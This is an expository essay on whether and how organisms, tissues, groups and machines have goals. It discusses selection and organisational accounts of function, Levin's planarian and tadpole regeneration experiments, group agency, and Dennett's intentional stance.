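Philosophers often test the selection view by imagining that lightning strikes a swamp and loose molecules happen to form an exact copy of a living cat. The copy stalks mice and its heart pumps blood, but neither the copy nor its heart has any history of selection. The heart therefore has no function on the selected effects view. If goals also require such a history, the copy's stalking has no goal.

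A defender can accept this result by arguing that no such cat will ever exist. A cell built from scratch would be harder to dismiss. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) point out in *A Matter of Time* that biologists cannot yet make a fully autonomous cell this way, but nothing obvious rules it out. One could say that the builder's plans take the place of selection, but then the cell's goals would depend on its builder, as a thermostat's arguably do.

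Ordinary animals raise a milder version of the problem, because an immune system can produce an antibody to a virus that none of the animal's ancestors met. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two responses. Millikan derives the new function from an older one, here the inherited capacity to make antibodies. Others extend the idea of selection to what happens within a lifetime, when the body keeps some variants and loses others. Neither response gives functions to the parts of a newly formed swamp cat, which has no ancestors and has not yet had time for selection within its own body.

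*An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009) makes the more general objection that if a part's function depends only on the past, naming that function gives us no information about what the part is doing for the organism now. Some versions of the selection view count only recent selection, which reduces the number of awkward cases, but the objection still applies because recent selection is also in the past.

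### How self-maintenance could supply a goal

The alternative goes back to Immanuel Kant, who described an organism as both cause and effect of itself, because its parts produce and maintain one another. Kant doubted that natural science could account for this. Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, argue that it can, using the idea of a constraint. A constraint channels a process but stays much the same while the process lasts, as a sloping board does when a ball rolls down it.

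The heart's chambers and valves constrain the flow of blood by sending it in one direction, and a single beat leaves them almost unchanged. Over a longer period, the heart needs oxygen and nutrients for its maintenance. The lungs take in the oxygen, and the blood vessels deliver it. The lungs and vessels are constraints too, and their cells would die without the blood that the heart pumps. Each of these parts therefore depends on others that it helps to maintain, an arrangement that Mossio and Bich call closure of constraints. The ball and the board lack this closure because the ball does nothing to maintain the board. An organism with closure still needs food and air from outside.

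Finally, Mossio and Bich argue from closure to a goal. An organism's activity helps maintain the conditions it needs to exist, so they identify its goal with its own existence. They think this fact also sets a standard, by which the heart ought to pump because otherwise the organism would die, and the heart with it. On their account, the goal belongs to the whole organism, and pumping is the heart's function. This fits Bourrat and Barron's view that the heart is a poor candidate for having a goal.

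A single cell has the same kind of organisation. Its membrane keeps the chemicals inside concentrated enough to react, and those reactions supply the materials that renew the membrane. Montévil and Mossio (2015) suggest that closure can also mark the boundaries between living systems. The boundary would then depend more on which parts maintain one another than on where an observer chooses to draw it.

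On this account, the swamp cat has a goal and its heart has a function from the first beat. The gas has neither, because it does nothing to maintain the walls that constrain it. Mossio and Bich exclude the water cycle for a similar reason. Rain feeds rivers, rivers feed lakes and seas, and these feed the clouds, but the cycle does not produce the slopes that direct the rivers. A river does carve its bed, but the cycle would continue even if it did not.

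However, the account applies the term "function" broadly. Mossio and colleagues allow that a nose may have the secondary function of supporting glasses, since this could help maintain a more complex way of life and thereby the nose itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the same case as a standard example of the accidental usefulness that a theory of functions should exclude.

Reproduction is a bigger problem. Many salmon die soon after they spawn, so spawning hardly helps them survive. Mossio and colleagues concede that reproductive traits do not help to maintain the individual that has them. Defenders of the account have since proposed that a self-maintaining system can extend across generations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez reply that this brings back Wright's kind of explanation, in which a trait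 exists now because of what earlier copies of it did.

### Flames, hurricanes and chemical cycles

A candle flame looks like a counterexample because it maintains several of the conditions it needs. It keeps the temperature high enough for burning and vaporises the wax that fuels it. Its heat also makes air rise, which draws in fresh oxygen and carries away the waste. The flame can even recover from a light draught.

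A hurricane does something similar on a much larger scale. Warm seawater evaporates, and the vapour releases heat as it rises and condenses. The heat makes the air rise faster, which draws in more moist air, and the stronger winds increase evaporation. When the storm moves over land it loses its supply of water vapour and dies out.

Mossio and colleagues accept that flames and hurricanes have closure, but they deny that the parts of these systems have functions. Different structures in an organism help to maintain the whole in different ways, whereas everything in a flame contributes to a single pattern, so the flame's parts have no distinct jobs.

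Mossio and Bich report that researchers disagree about whether the whole flame has a goal. Some think that external conditions are enough to determine how a flame behaves, as with the water cycle. Others think that the flame helps to maintain itself. Mossio and Bich have supported the second position, and they accept that the flame therefore has a minimal kind of goal. This is a substantial concession, because they wanted to identify something special about life. Field theory also attributes a goal to the hurricane, but on different grounds.

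The selection view excludes both cases more easily. One candle can light another, but the new flame's size and colour depend on its own wick and wax, so it inherits nothing that selection could favour. The selection view may still apply to some nonliving things. Mossio and Bich cite Bedau's suggestion that some crystals could reproduce, vary and pass on their differences, in which case the crystals would have selected effects too.

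García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, raises a related objection based on autocatalysis, in which chemicals speed up the production of more chemicals of the same kind. He argues that autocatalysis meets the criteria for self-production that the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed, but is not teleological. Mossio and colleagues have a partial answer. On their account, a catalyst that only copies itself has no function. If some of the molecules also formed a membrane that kept the raw materials together, the membrane and the catalysts would have different functions. This answer is about functions, and does not settle whether autocatalysis without a membrane has a goal.

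García-Valdecasas also argues that closure cannot specify norms, and this seems the more serious objection. A flame must stay above a certain temperature or it will go out, but it does not follow that the flame ought to stay hot or does badly by going out. When defenders of closure say that a heart must pump or the organism will die, they are also stating a condition for something to continue. They need to explain why continuing is a standard for the organism but only an outcome for the flame, and the organism's greater complexity does not obviously account for the difference.

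### The guided missile

A guided missile has the opposite combination of properties. It corrects its course well but does nothing to maintain itself, and it destroys itself when it succeeds, so its goal can hardly be its own continued existence. Mossio and Bich would treat it as they treat a knife, whose purpose comes from the people who design and use it. Natural selection did not shape the missile either, although engineers may have kept the designs that worked and discarded the rest. Mayr would probably be more willing to call it goal-directed, since he included a clock and the missile has a program.

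The organisational account explains well why nothing is good or bad for a homing missile. But the missile still turns when its target turns, and its feedback loop explains this without reference to self-maintenance. It therefore seems better to say that the missile has a goal but no interests than to deny that it has a goal. Nagel's supporters would agree, while defenders of self-maintenance would reply that if a system has no stake in a goal, that goal comes only from its users.

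### What kind of teleology is left?

In *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?*, Cuciniello (2026) defends part of the organisational account but argues that it covers less of biology than its supporters hope. In what Cuciniello calls the minimal model, an organism's goal is to preserve a stable organisation. When a person loses a kidney, for example, the other one grows and takes over its work. Cuciniello argues that the whole consists of the relations between its parts, which stay the same while the body constantly replaces its material. This is a reply to the possible objection that, because the material changes, the whole that acts and the whole that benefits are never quite the same thing.

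This works for a healthy adult body but not for growth. If a tadpole's goal is to preserve its present organisation, it is hard to see why the animal dismantles its gills and tail. Bich (2024), in *Organisational teleology 2.0*, accepts that closure is too narrow a basis and appeals instead to a living system's ability to control its internal workings and behaviour in ways that maintain it. The bacterium *E. coli*, for example, switches genes on and off according to which sugars are available. On this broader model, the tadpole maintains itself at every stage while also controlling how it changes, and becoming a frog is not a distant end that the earlier stages serve.

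Cuciniello then asks where the control systems get their goals. The tadpole's present need to stay alive doesn't explain why it turns into a frog rather than something else. Defenders sometimes say that the control systems evolved, but then natural selection seems to have set the goals. This would undermine the claim that an organism's goals come from its own organisation.

The two sources of goals can also give conflicting standards. Cuciniello imagines a goat born with two legs that manages to live. It is defective if judged by what selection favoured in goats, but as sound as any other goat if judged by whether its parts together keep it alive. Cuciniello tentatively resolves the conflict by treating the whole lineage as a larger system that maintains itself, in which organisms help to shape the evolution that gives their descendants their goals. This might explain the tadpole, but it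 would make goals depend on history again, and a swamp tadpole, which has no lineage, would still turn into a frog as reliably as any other.

### Extending the account to behaviour and time

Keeping the body alive does not explain every goal people and animals have. Someone can work hard on a crossword that makes no difference to her survival. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, therefore look for a second kind of self-maintenance in behaviour. A habit strengthens the nerves and muscles that produce it, which makes it more likely to recur. They think that one habit alone is more like a parasite than an agent, and that standards of success appear only when many habits depend on one another, so that a failure in one can disrupt the rest.

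On their account, a goal is a temporary constraint on this network of habits. They set three requirements for goal-directed behaviour. The system must start an action in relation to the goal, adjust it when something interferes, and end it appropriately, by recognising success, persisting or coherently giving up. The last requirement helps with aims that people drop, such as the unfinished novel, because giving up for a reason is one way a goal can shape behaviour. It may also help with the cat, which would stop waiting if it caught a mouse, whether or not a mouse is there. A missile can meet at least the first two requirements, but it has no network of habits that its failure could disrupt.

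Barandiaran and Rama apply this account to a mistake that the psychologist Jean Piaget described. A baby repeatedly finds a toy in one place, then watches someone hide it in another, but still reaches for the first place. They explain the mistake as a breakdown in coordination among the baby's own goals and habits, so they can identify it as a mistake without appealing to evolutionary history. Such coordination is a more convincing source of standards than bare survival, although it is unclear how interdependent a set of habits must be to form a network with goals of its own.

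López-Díaz and Gershenson add that self-maintenance has to be described over time, because constraints act, decay and are replaced at different speeds. Suppose a cell has 1,000 copies of an enzyme and loses 10 per cent of them every hour. It has to make 100 an hour to keep the number steady, and if it made none, it would have about 80 left after a day. Over one second the enzymes look like fixed machinery, but over a day the cell can be seen producing them. A thermostat's parts also look fixed over one second, but the thermostat does nothing to replace its own switch.

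López-Díaz and Gershenson also separate goal-directedness from agency. A system is goal-directed if it tends to maintain the organisation that keeps it viable. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all be stable, but they differ in where the standards for their stability come from. A goal-directed system is an agent only if it also adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen. This distinction allows a goal to be attributed to a simple cell without implying that the cell plans ahead.

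### What the market would be trying to do

The wheat market might have closure if we include its institutions as well as its prices. Suppose traders pay fees to an exchange, which uses the money to enforce contracts. Reliable contracts attract more traders, who pay more fees. Each part then does a different job and helps to maintain the others. Mossio and Bich tie goals to closure rather than to being an organism, and they are willing to include ecosystems if they turn out to have closure. They do not discuss markets, but their reasoning could extend to this one.

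The goal would be the market's survival, however, rather than the price at which supply meets demand. A market can survive for years while its prices swing widely, and it can settle on a price just before it closes for good. Likewise, under selection, if exchanges with strict rules outlasted the others and new exchanges copied them, enforcing contracts might be a function of those rules, but the settled price would still need a separate explanation.

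## The view that cells, tissues, colonies and groups have goals of their own

Defenders of self-maintenance accounts usually attribute the goal to the whole organism and functions to its parts. The biologist Michael Levin thinks this overlooks most of the goals in a living body. On his view, cells, tissues, animals and colonies can all pursue goals at the same time, and a whole can pursue a goal that none of its parts pursues. *Mind Everywhere* (Levin and Resnik 2026) gives the latest version of his case.

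### A practical test for goals

Levin and Resnik define an agent as a system that can promote its goals, and a goal as an outcome that an agent promotes. These definitions are circular on their own, so Levin and Resnik rely mostly on a practical test. A system has a goal if the methods of control engineering or behavioural science give people a good way to predict and control it. For example, someone who wants a room at 20 degrees can set the thermostat and let it switch the heater on and off. If a biologist can change what a tissue is building and leave the details to its cells, Levin and Resnik would say that the tissue has a goal.

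Levin and Resnik hold that a system needs at least persistence and plasticity to have goals. A thermostat has both but a lump of granite has neither, so they deny that they are attributing minds to all matter. They list 24 further abilities that make a system more intelligent, including learning, planning and moral judgement. Following the psychologist William James, they define intelligence only as the capacity to reach a goal by different means. They also say that a system can have a goal it never reaches, as when a human embryo has the goal of forming a child but the pregnancy ends in miscarriage.

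According to Levin and Resnik, getting a large result from a small intervention is one sign that researchers have found a system's goal. They cite an experiment in which a 24-hour treatment led an animal to regrow a leg over the next year and a half. But this sign can't be enough, because a match can burn down a forest that has no goal of burning. It matters more whether the process makes up for disturbances along the way, and Levin and Resnik accept that only experiments that disturb a system can show how intelligent it is.

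### The cognitive light cone

In physics, the light cone of an event contains everything that could affect the event, or that the event could affect, without anything travelling faster than light. Levin borrowed the term for a system's "cognitive light cone", the span of space and time over which its goals extend. The cone's size depends on how far away a state of affairs can be, in distance or time, and still move the system to do something about it. A bacterium responds to the food around it and compares the current level with the level a few seconds earlier. A person may campaign for a law in another country that will take effect after her death, so her cognitive light cone is much larger.

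In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"*, Levin (2019) proposes that evolution enlarged the scale of the goals organisms can pursue step by step, from simple self-regulation through memory and anticipation to the large-scale goals of whole bodies. Communication between cells is central to this proposal. A lone cell can only keep its own chemistry within limits. Once channels called gap junctions connect it to its neighbours, signals from damage elsewhere can reach it, and the connected cells can correct errors much larger than any one of them. For example, a salamander that loses part of a leg regrows just the missing part.

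The light cone helps us compare goals, but it can't show that a system has one, because we have to identify a goal before we can measure how far it extends. The light cone's size is also a poor guide to a system's sophistication, since a thermostat in an aircraft hangar regulates a far larger space than a bacterium does.

### Two-headed flatworms

Planarians are flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a small piece. Durant, Morokuma and colleagues (2017), in *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, cut the heads and tails off genetically identical worms and kept the trunks for three days in octanol, which blocks gap junctions. They then moved the trunks to plain water. Three weeks after the cut, about 25 per cent of nearly 600 trunks had grown a head at each end, 72 per cent looked normal, and the rest were misshapen and had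 no eyes.

Octanol leaves the worms' tissues within a day, but its effects lasted for months. When Durant and colleagues cut both heads off 100 two-headed worms and left the trunks in plain water, all 100 grew two heads again. They also cut 155 octanol-treated worms that looked normal, again in plain water, and 23 per cent grew two heads. Trunks of this size from untreated worms never do that.

Durant and colleagues then looked for how the normal-looking worms differed from untreated ones. The genes they checked were active in the usual places and the stem cells were distributed as usual, but the worms differed electrically. Every cell has a voltage across its outer membrane, and in an untreated worm this voltage is weaker at the head than at the tail. A voltage-sensitive dye showed that treated worms that later grew two heads had a head-like voltage in their tails, at least in the outer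 cell layers that the dye could reveal.

To test whether the voltage mattered, Durant and colleagues cut 102 two-headed worms and treated them with a drug that strengthens the voltage. Thirty-four per cent regrew with one head and kept doing so through at least four more rounds of cutting. None of the 102 worms in the comparison group regrew with one head.

Levin sees this as the resetting of a goal. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), he says the anatomy that an animal restores is like the temperature set on a thermostat, and argues that experience can change it. In another of his examples, a deer that injures an antler at a certain point can grow antlers with an extra branch at the same point in later years, long after the injured one has fallen off.

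Durant and colleagues' model can also be read purely mechanistically. A signal passes from the front of the worm to the back and makes normal regrowth more likely. Octanol interrupts the signal, so the processes that build heads and tails compete at the rear wound, and the outcome depends on chance. If a tail forms, it has the wrong voltage, which keeps blocking the signal after the octanol has gone. The drug restores the voltage, so the signal can pass again. No step in the model requires anything to represent a finished worm, although Durant and colleagues call the signal a memory.

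The proportions fit this reading well. If a quarter of the one-headed worms grow two heads in each round and no two-headed worm ever changes back, the share with one head after *n* rounds is 0.75<sup>*n*</sup>, or about 32 per cent after four. The proportions are harder to explain if the worm works like a thermostat, which has one setting at a time. Durant and colleagues found that neighbouring pieces of the same worm could grow into different forms, so the voltage in a normal-looking worm seems to set the odds of the two outcomes without determining which one occurs.

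Levin's comparison fits the two-headed worms better, because they restore the same anatomy every time until someone changes their voltage. The experiment shows that a lasting physical state, separate from the worm's DNA sequence, helps determine which body it rebuilds. Voltage may be only one step in the process, since *Physiological controls of large-scale patterning in planarian regeneration* (2016) describes drugs that act on serotonin and dopamine pathways and also produce two-headed or headless worms.

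Cell-by-cell rules can account for more elaborate changes too. In *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies*, Emmons-Bell, Durant and colleagues (2015) treated another planarian species with octanol, and some of the worms regrew heads shaped like those of other species. A computer model of cells and the physical forces on them reproduced the new shapes.

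### Tadpoles that repair their faces

The planarian experiment changed the anatomy that an animal restores, while experiments on tadpoles of the African clawed frog disrupted the anatomy itself and left the animal to recover. In *Normalized Shape and Location of Perturbed Craniofacial Structures in the Xenopus Tadpole* (2012), Vandenberg, Adams and Levin interfered with a pump that moves hydrogen ions across cell membranes in frog embryos, which deformed the tadpoles' faces in many ways. Some of the deformities became less severe before the tadpoles turned into frogs.

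Levin argues in *Bioelectric networks* (2023) that when a tadpole has a misplaced eye, the organs of its face take new paths and move different distances, as needed, to form a normal frog face. This is a good example of plasticity, because the frog's eye would also be misplaced if each part of the face always moved a fixed distance in a fixed direction.

Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025), in *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, found a case in which the repair fails. They exposed embryos to either thioridazine (90 micromoles per litre) or ivermectin (1 micromole per litre), then returned them to a drug-free solution. They measured the tadpoles' faces around the time feeding began and again as the hind legs started to form. At the first measurement, the angle of the mouth was clearly abnormal in both groups (p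 < 0.0001 compared with untreated tadpoles). By the second, the angle in the thioridazine group was no longer measurably different from that in untreated tadpoles, while in the ivermectin group it had become more abnormal. Eye shape also returned to normal in the thioridazine group, but in the ivermectin group it was normal at first and abnormal later.

Even the successful repair was incomplete, because the lower-jaw cartilages of the thioridazine group remained slightly abnormal. Jones and colleagues counted a feature as "corrected" when they could no longer detect a significant difference from untreated tadpoles, which does not show that the feature had become normal.

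On a mechanistic reading, many local interactions in the tissues tend to produce the same face, and ivermectin disrupts one or more of them. Two genes for enzymes that break down tissue so it can be rebuilt were more active in the tadpoles that recovered, as was a gene that regulates them. Neighbouring cartilages may also push one another towards or away from their usual positions as they grow. Untreated tadpoles' faces become more alike at this age too, so ordinary growth may account for some of the correction.

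Someone who thinks tissues have goals could say that the ivermectin tadpoles still had a normal face as their target but lacked the means to reach it, or that ivermectin had changed the target. The second explanation isn't far-fetched, because ivermectin can produce two-headed planarians by altering cell voltages. But unless researchers can test the two explanations separately, the idea of a target explains success and failure equally easily. One test would be to switch on the missing enzymes in ivermectin tadpoles. If the faces then became normal, the drug had probably damaged the means of reaching the target. If the tissue started to rebuild but consistently stopped at the same abnormal face, a changed target would be more plausible.

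### From useful ideas to real goals

Levin and Resnik accept that chemistry underlies every result of this kind. But they argue that knowing the chemistry was not enough to make the discoveries, which came from treating tissues as systems that store information and solve problems. They think if such ideas keep leading to new results, scientists should accept that the tissues really belong on a spectrum of minds.

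Levin and Resnik's record of discoveries is a good reason to keep using goal language in the laboratory, but it is weaker evidence that tissues literally have goals, because a mistaken idea can lead to a real discovery. The engineer Sadi Carnot, for example, found the limit on the efficiency of heat engines while thinking of heat as a fluid. Levin and Resnik also say that detecting agency depends on the observer, which fits better with treating goals as useful descriptions than as facts about tissues.

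DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) are more critical. In *Biological agency*, they argue that current biology does not support the claim that neither bodily mechanisms nor natural selection can explain the agency of organisms. The science writer Philip Ball replies, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, that their target is too broad. His reply seems fair in the case of Levin and Resnik, who expect a mechanism in every case. But DiFrisco also told Quanta Magazine (2026) that agency is a psychological concept, and that extending it to all of life risks implying that every living thing has a hidden self-awareness. This objection does apply to Levin and Resnik. They explicitly set consciousness aside, but their use of words such as "intelligence" and "memory" makes the implication hard to avoid.

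### Moving an entity to a random place

Bourrat and Barron propose a test for identifying entities that might have goals of their own. An entity is a candidate if it could be moved to a random place in its normal environment and still maintain itself for some time and reproduce. Its normal environment is the surroundings with which it usually exchanges material, energy or information. If it could survive and reproduce only after someone fitted it back into a particular place in a larger system, any goal more plausibly belongs to that system. The test does not depend on which ideas lead to discoveries, but it covers only the goals of survival and reproduction, and it does not settle whether the candidates have goals.

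A human gene fails the test because, if moved to a random place in the nucleus, it would usually lack the stretch of DNA at which copying starts. Outside the nucleus, the cell might destroy it as foreign. A chromosome contains such starting points, so it could be copied anywhere in the nucleus but not in the rest of the cell. Retrotransposons are pieces of DNA that spread through the genome when enzymes copy them into RNA and then back into DNA at a new position. Those that carry the instructions for these enzymes pass, and the rest pass only if other retrotransposons in the cell supply the enzymes.

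Free-living cells pass easily. Many animal cells can also survive being moved within the body, and some can reproduce there, although a long motor neuron could not. Tissues generally fail. A skin graft, for example, dies unless it connects to a blood supply. Organs such as the heart fail for a similar reason. Most organisms pass, and so do many insect colonies. Beekeepers routinely move hives, and many ant colonies move and split on their own.

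A cell can pass the test while the tissue that contains it fails and the organism that contains the tissue passes. This counts against the idea that each larger unit adds a larger goal. In Levin's experiments, a planarian trunk passes because it can regrow a whole worm almost anywhere in its pond, but a tadpole's face fails, so if the face's repair has a goal, the goal belongs to the tadpole.

Bourrat and Barron admit that the result depends on the environment chosen, as the chromosome shows, and that the choice is partly arbitrary. Miniature organs grown in a laboratory, for instance, may seem to pass because they survive outside the body, but they fail if the environment is the whole laboratory, since they would die almost anywhere except in their controlled dishes. A newborn baby is a more awkward case, because she can clearly want milk, yet if left at a random place in her family's house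 she would survive only if an adult found her. Bourrat and Barron could reply that her normal environment includes parents who would look for her. That is reasonable, but it makes her result depend on what other people do.

The test may also require too much independence. A motor neuron cannot survive alone, but in a developing embryo its fibre grows towards a particular muscle and can sometimes reach it by an unusual route. The neuron shows persistence and plasticity even though it fails the test. Living independently and steering towards something are different abilities, and Levin's examples mostly concern steering.

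### Giving a part the goal of its whole

Bourrat and Barron describe cells and organisms as teleological only in a weak sense. A weakly teleological system is a candidate for having goals, but physics and chemistry could in principle explain everything it does. Strong teleology would require some behavior that only goals could explain, and Bourrat and Barron think it has no place in biology. Levin and Resnik also deny that minds are irreducible, so the two sides agree more than their language suggests. They disagree mainly about which systems qualify as candidates for having goals, although Levin and Resnik add that some larger systems have causal powers that their parts lack, a claim that depends on the theory of causal emergence.

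Bourrat and Barron worry most about attributing a whole's goal to one of its parts, which they call a form of the metonymic fallacy. A liver helps to keep an animal alive, but it doesn't follow that the liver is trying to do so. The same mistake is possible with a tadpole's face. Bourrat and Barron still accept goal language as shorthand for such parts, and even for genes, as long as biologists remember that it is shorthand.

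People once thought that worker bees existed to serve the queen and raise her young. This view hid conflicts of interest in the hive, where the workers collectively control the queen more than they serve her. Similarly, in the 1960s, some biologists explained animals' behaviour as being for the good of the group. Critics pointed out that this ignored what natural selection favours in individuals. A colony or group could still have a goal, but these cases show that assuming one can lead biologists to overlook what its members are doing.

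### How far ahead a system looks

Bourrat and Barron note that a cheetah's goal could be to catch its prey or to produce offspring, depending on the time period considered. Another proposal sorts goals by how far ahead a system's internal model reaches. Under this proposal, goal-directedness occurs at many scales but is not of the same kind at all of them.

The proposal is based on the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, which describes a self-organising system as if it had a model of what causes its sensations. If the model gives an observation the probability *p*, the observation's surprisal is −ln *p*, which is about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Free energy is the surprisal plus a penalty for how far the system's estimate of the causes is from the best estimate its model allows. The penalty is never negative, so free energy can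 never be lower than surprisal. A system can reduce its free energy by improving its estimate, or by acting so that its observations become less surprising, as when an animal that is too hot moves into the shade.

A system with temporal depth can also look beyond the present and compare the futures that different actions would bring about. In the theory, an action's score is its expected loss minus the information it is expected to provide, and the system takes the action with the lowest score. Suppose a woman has a cup of tea that may be too hot. In invented units, sipping it has an expected loss of 3, because she may burn her tongue, but should give her 1 unit of information about its temperature, so it scores 2. Adding cold milk has an expected loss of 1 and gives her no information, so it scores 1, and she adds the milk.

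The tea cools toward room temperature at a rate that depends only on the current difference between the two temperatures, so it moves toward an end state without any model of the future. On this proposal, evolution is in the same category as the tea, because natural selection acts on the organisms that exist now and does not compare possible future ones. A single cell may also not model the future deeply enough to have the more advanced kind of goal, while people and other animals that anticipate what will happen do.

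A system with a long light cone may lack temporal depth. A planarian takes weeks to regrow, but its cells might respond at each moment only to the signals around them. A young squirrel buries nuts before its first winter, perhaps without any model of winter. To find out whether a system looks ahead, researchers would have to change the likely consequences of an action and see whether the system changes its behaviour before those consequences occur. Without such tests, researchers who adopt the proposal could attribute deep models to any behaviour that looks clever, since the free energy principle already describes systems as if they had models.

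### Three judges and a group's point of view

The members of a human group clearly have goals, so the question here is whether the group has any beyond theirs. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some organised groups do. They think an agent must represent how things are, have aims for how things should be, and be able to act on both. A group can meet these conditions without any mysterious group mind, because its attitudes depend entirely on its members and how they are organised. But List and Pettit argue that we cannot always find the group's view on a question by asking what most of its members think about it.

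Their best-known illustration is a court of three judges who must decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. By law, the defendant is liable only if the contract forbade a certain action and the defendant did it.

| | Did the contract forbid the action? | Did the defendant do it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
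| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's views are consistent, but the majority views are inconsistent with each other, because two of the three judges accept each premise and two reject the conclusion that follows from the premises. If the court votes only on liability, it finds for the defendant but cannot give reasons that a majority accepts. If it votes on the premises and draws the conclusion from them, it finds the defendant liable, although most of the judges disagree.

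The problem extends beyond majority voting. In 2002, List and Pettit proved that in cases with this structure, no voting rule can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgements while meeting three modest conditions. The rule has to work whatever consistent opinions the members hold, count all members equally and treat every question in the same way. To guarantee complete and consistent judgements, a group therefore has to give up one of these conditions, for example by letting its answers to some questions settle the others.

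The case shows that a group can reach a judgement that most of its members reject, and can have good reasons for doing so, but it doesn't show that the group has a goal. Liability is a judgement about what is true, not an aim, and a clerk could reach the verdict by applying a rule to the votes. Individual judges can also manipulate the result to serve their own aims. If Judge B cares only about the result, she can pretend to think the contract allowed the action, and the court will then find for the defendant.

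Pettit gives an example that comes closer to a group having goals. A political party votes at different times of the year on taxes, defence spending and other spending. Suppose it has three members and has ruled out borrowing. One wants to keep taxes down, spend more on defence and cut everything else. Another wants to keep taxes down, cut defence and spend more on everything else. The third wants higher taxes and more spending on both. Each member's plan is affordable, but majorities will vote for low taxes, more defence spending and more of everything else, which the party cannot afford. To act on its decisions, the party has to let earlier votes limit later ones, and it may then follow a plan that most of its members would have voted against.

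That is a better candidate for a group goal, because the plan guides what the party does over time. But the members may simply be keeping a promise to one another, in which case their separate intentions explain everything. The case would be stronger if the plan outlasted them. Suppose all three left, and their replacements would have chosen a different plan but still corrected the budget whenever it drifted from the old one, because the party's rules required it. The new members' preferences would not explain the corrections, and it would be more natural to say that the party was pursuing the plan.

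## The view that goals are useful descriptions of behaviour

Someone who says that the party is pursuing the old plan can predict that it will correct next year's budget, without knowing anything about the new members. For Dennett, this kind of predictive success justifies talk of beliefs and goals. In his view, what a system is made of and how it came to exist matter less than how well people can predict it by treating it as something that wants things.

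### Three ways to predict a system

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, described three strategies for prediction, which he called stances. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts a system's behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of nature, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the physical details and assumes that the system will work as designed. For example, anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at it, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But if someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, only the physical stance is useful for predicting what it will do.

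An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe, given what it has been able to perceive, and what it ought to want, given its needs. She then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For example, she can attribute to the cat at the empty mouse hole a desire for a mouse and a false belief that one is inside, and predict that the cat will keep waiting. She can make this prediction even though the mouse is dead, because it depends only on the cat's belief and desire.

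Dennett applies this strategy to people, clams, chess computers and thermostats. It even works a little for lightning, which an electrician once told him always "wants" the best path to the ground. Dennett himself raised the objection that the strategy applies too widely, since the lectern in a lecture room behaves exactly like a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there.

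Dennett answered that everyone already knew the lectern would stay where it was and chose beliefs and desires for it to match, so attributing them added no predictive power. With a chess computer, the intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict the next move. Most legal moves are bad, so assuming that the computer wants to win may leave only half a dozen to consider.

### Observers who could predict every particle

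This answer seems to make goals depend on the observer's ignorance. An engineer who fully understands a thermostat has no need to say that it wants anything. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians who understand people as well as engineers understand thermostats. They can calculate the path of every particle on Wall Street, so they know days in advance where the Dow Jones index will close. They never mention beliefs or desires, so it may seem that, from their point of view, people don't have any.

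Dennett replied that the Martians would miss a real pattern in human affairs. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and they predict every movement of his fingers on the telephone and every vibration of his vocal cords. But he could have placed the order with countless other movements, or someone else could have placed it, and the market would have gone on in much the same way. The Martians would not see what all these possible events have in common.

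Dennett also imagined a prediction contest between a Martian and a human being. Both hear a woman on the telephone confirm that the caller is bringing the boss home within the hour, and ask the caller to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only by calculating everything that happens on the way, including the braking that prevents a collision five miles from the house. The human's success without these calculations would look like magic to the Martian.

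The Martians could presumably discover the pattern through physics alone, by repeating their calculations for thousands of slightly different brokers and noticing that the market hardly changed. This would be consistent with Dennett's claim that the pattern exists no matter who finds it, and that a list of particle movements does not by itself reveal it.

### When a pattern is real

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, proposed that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full listing, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. His example is a picture of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety, with ten black dots followed by ten white ones and so on along each row. A full listing takes 900 bits, one for the colour of each dot, but stating the rule takes far fewer. If the printer makes mistakes, the description also has to include the exceptions, but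 it may still be shorter than the full listing.

A pattern can pass this test despite a lot of noise. If nine dots are the wrong colour, giving the position of each takes 10 bits, so the exceptions add only 90 bits to the rule. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, an efficient code can still specify which ones in about 730 bits. If half of them are wrong, the exceptions alone take about 900 bits, and the rule saves nothing. Similarly, a person can often act against her goals and still be usefully described in terms of them.

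Dennett used the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, to connect patterns of dots to goals. The game is played out on a grid of cells, each of which is on or off and has eight neighbours. At each step, a cell stays as it is if exactly two of its neighbours are on, turns or stays on if exactly three are, and otherwise turns or stays off. This rule is the complete physics of the grid. Yet some groups of cells, such as the five-cell "glider", travel across the grid, although the rule does not include movement.

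Mathematicians have proved that such groups could form a working computer. By one estimate, a version that can also copy itself would need about 10 trillion cells. It could run a chess program, and an observer who knew this could predict what the grid would do by working out the best chess move. This would take vastly less effort than applying the rule to trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. The rule is never wrong, but the chess prediction sometimes fails, because the program may play badly or stray cells may damage the computer.

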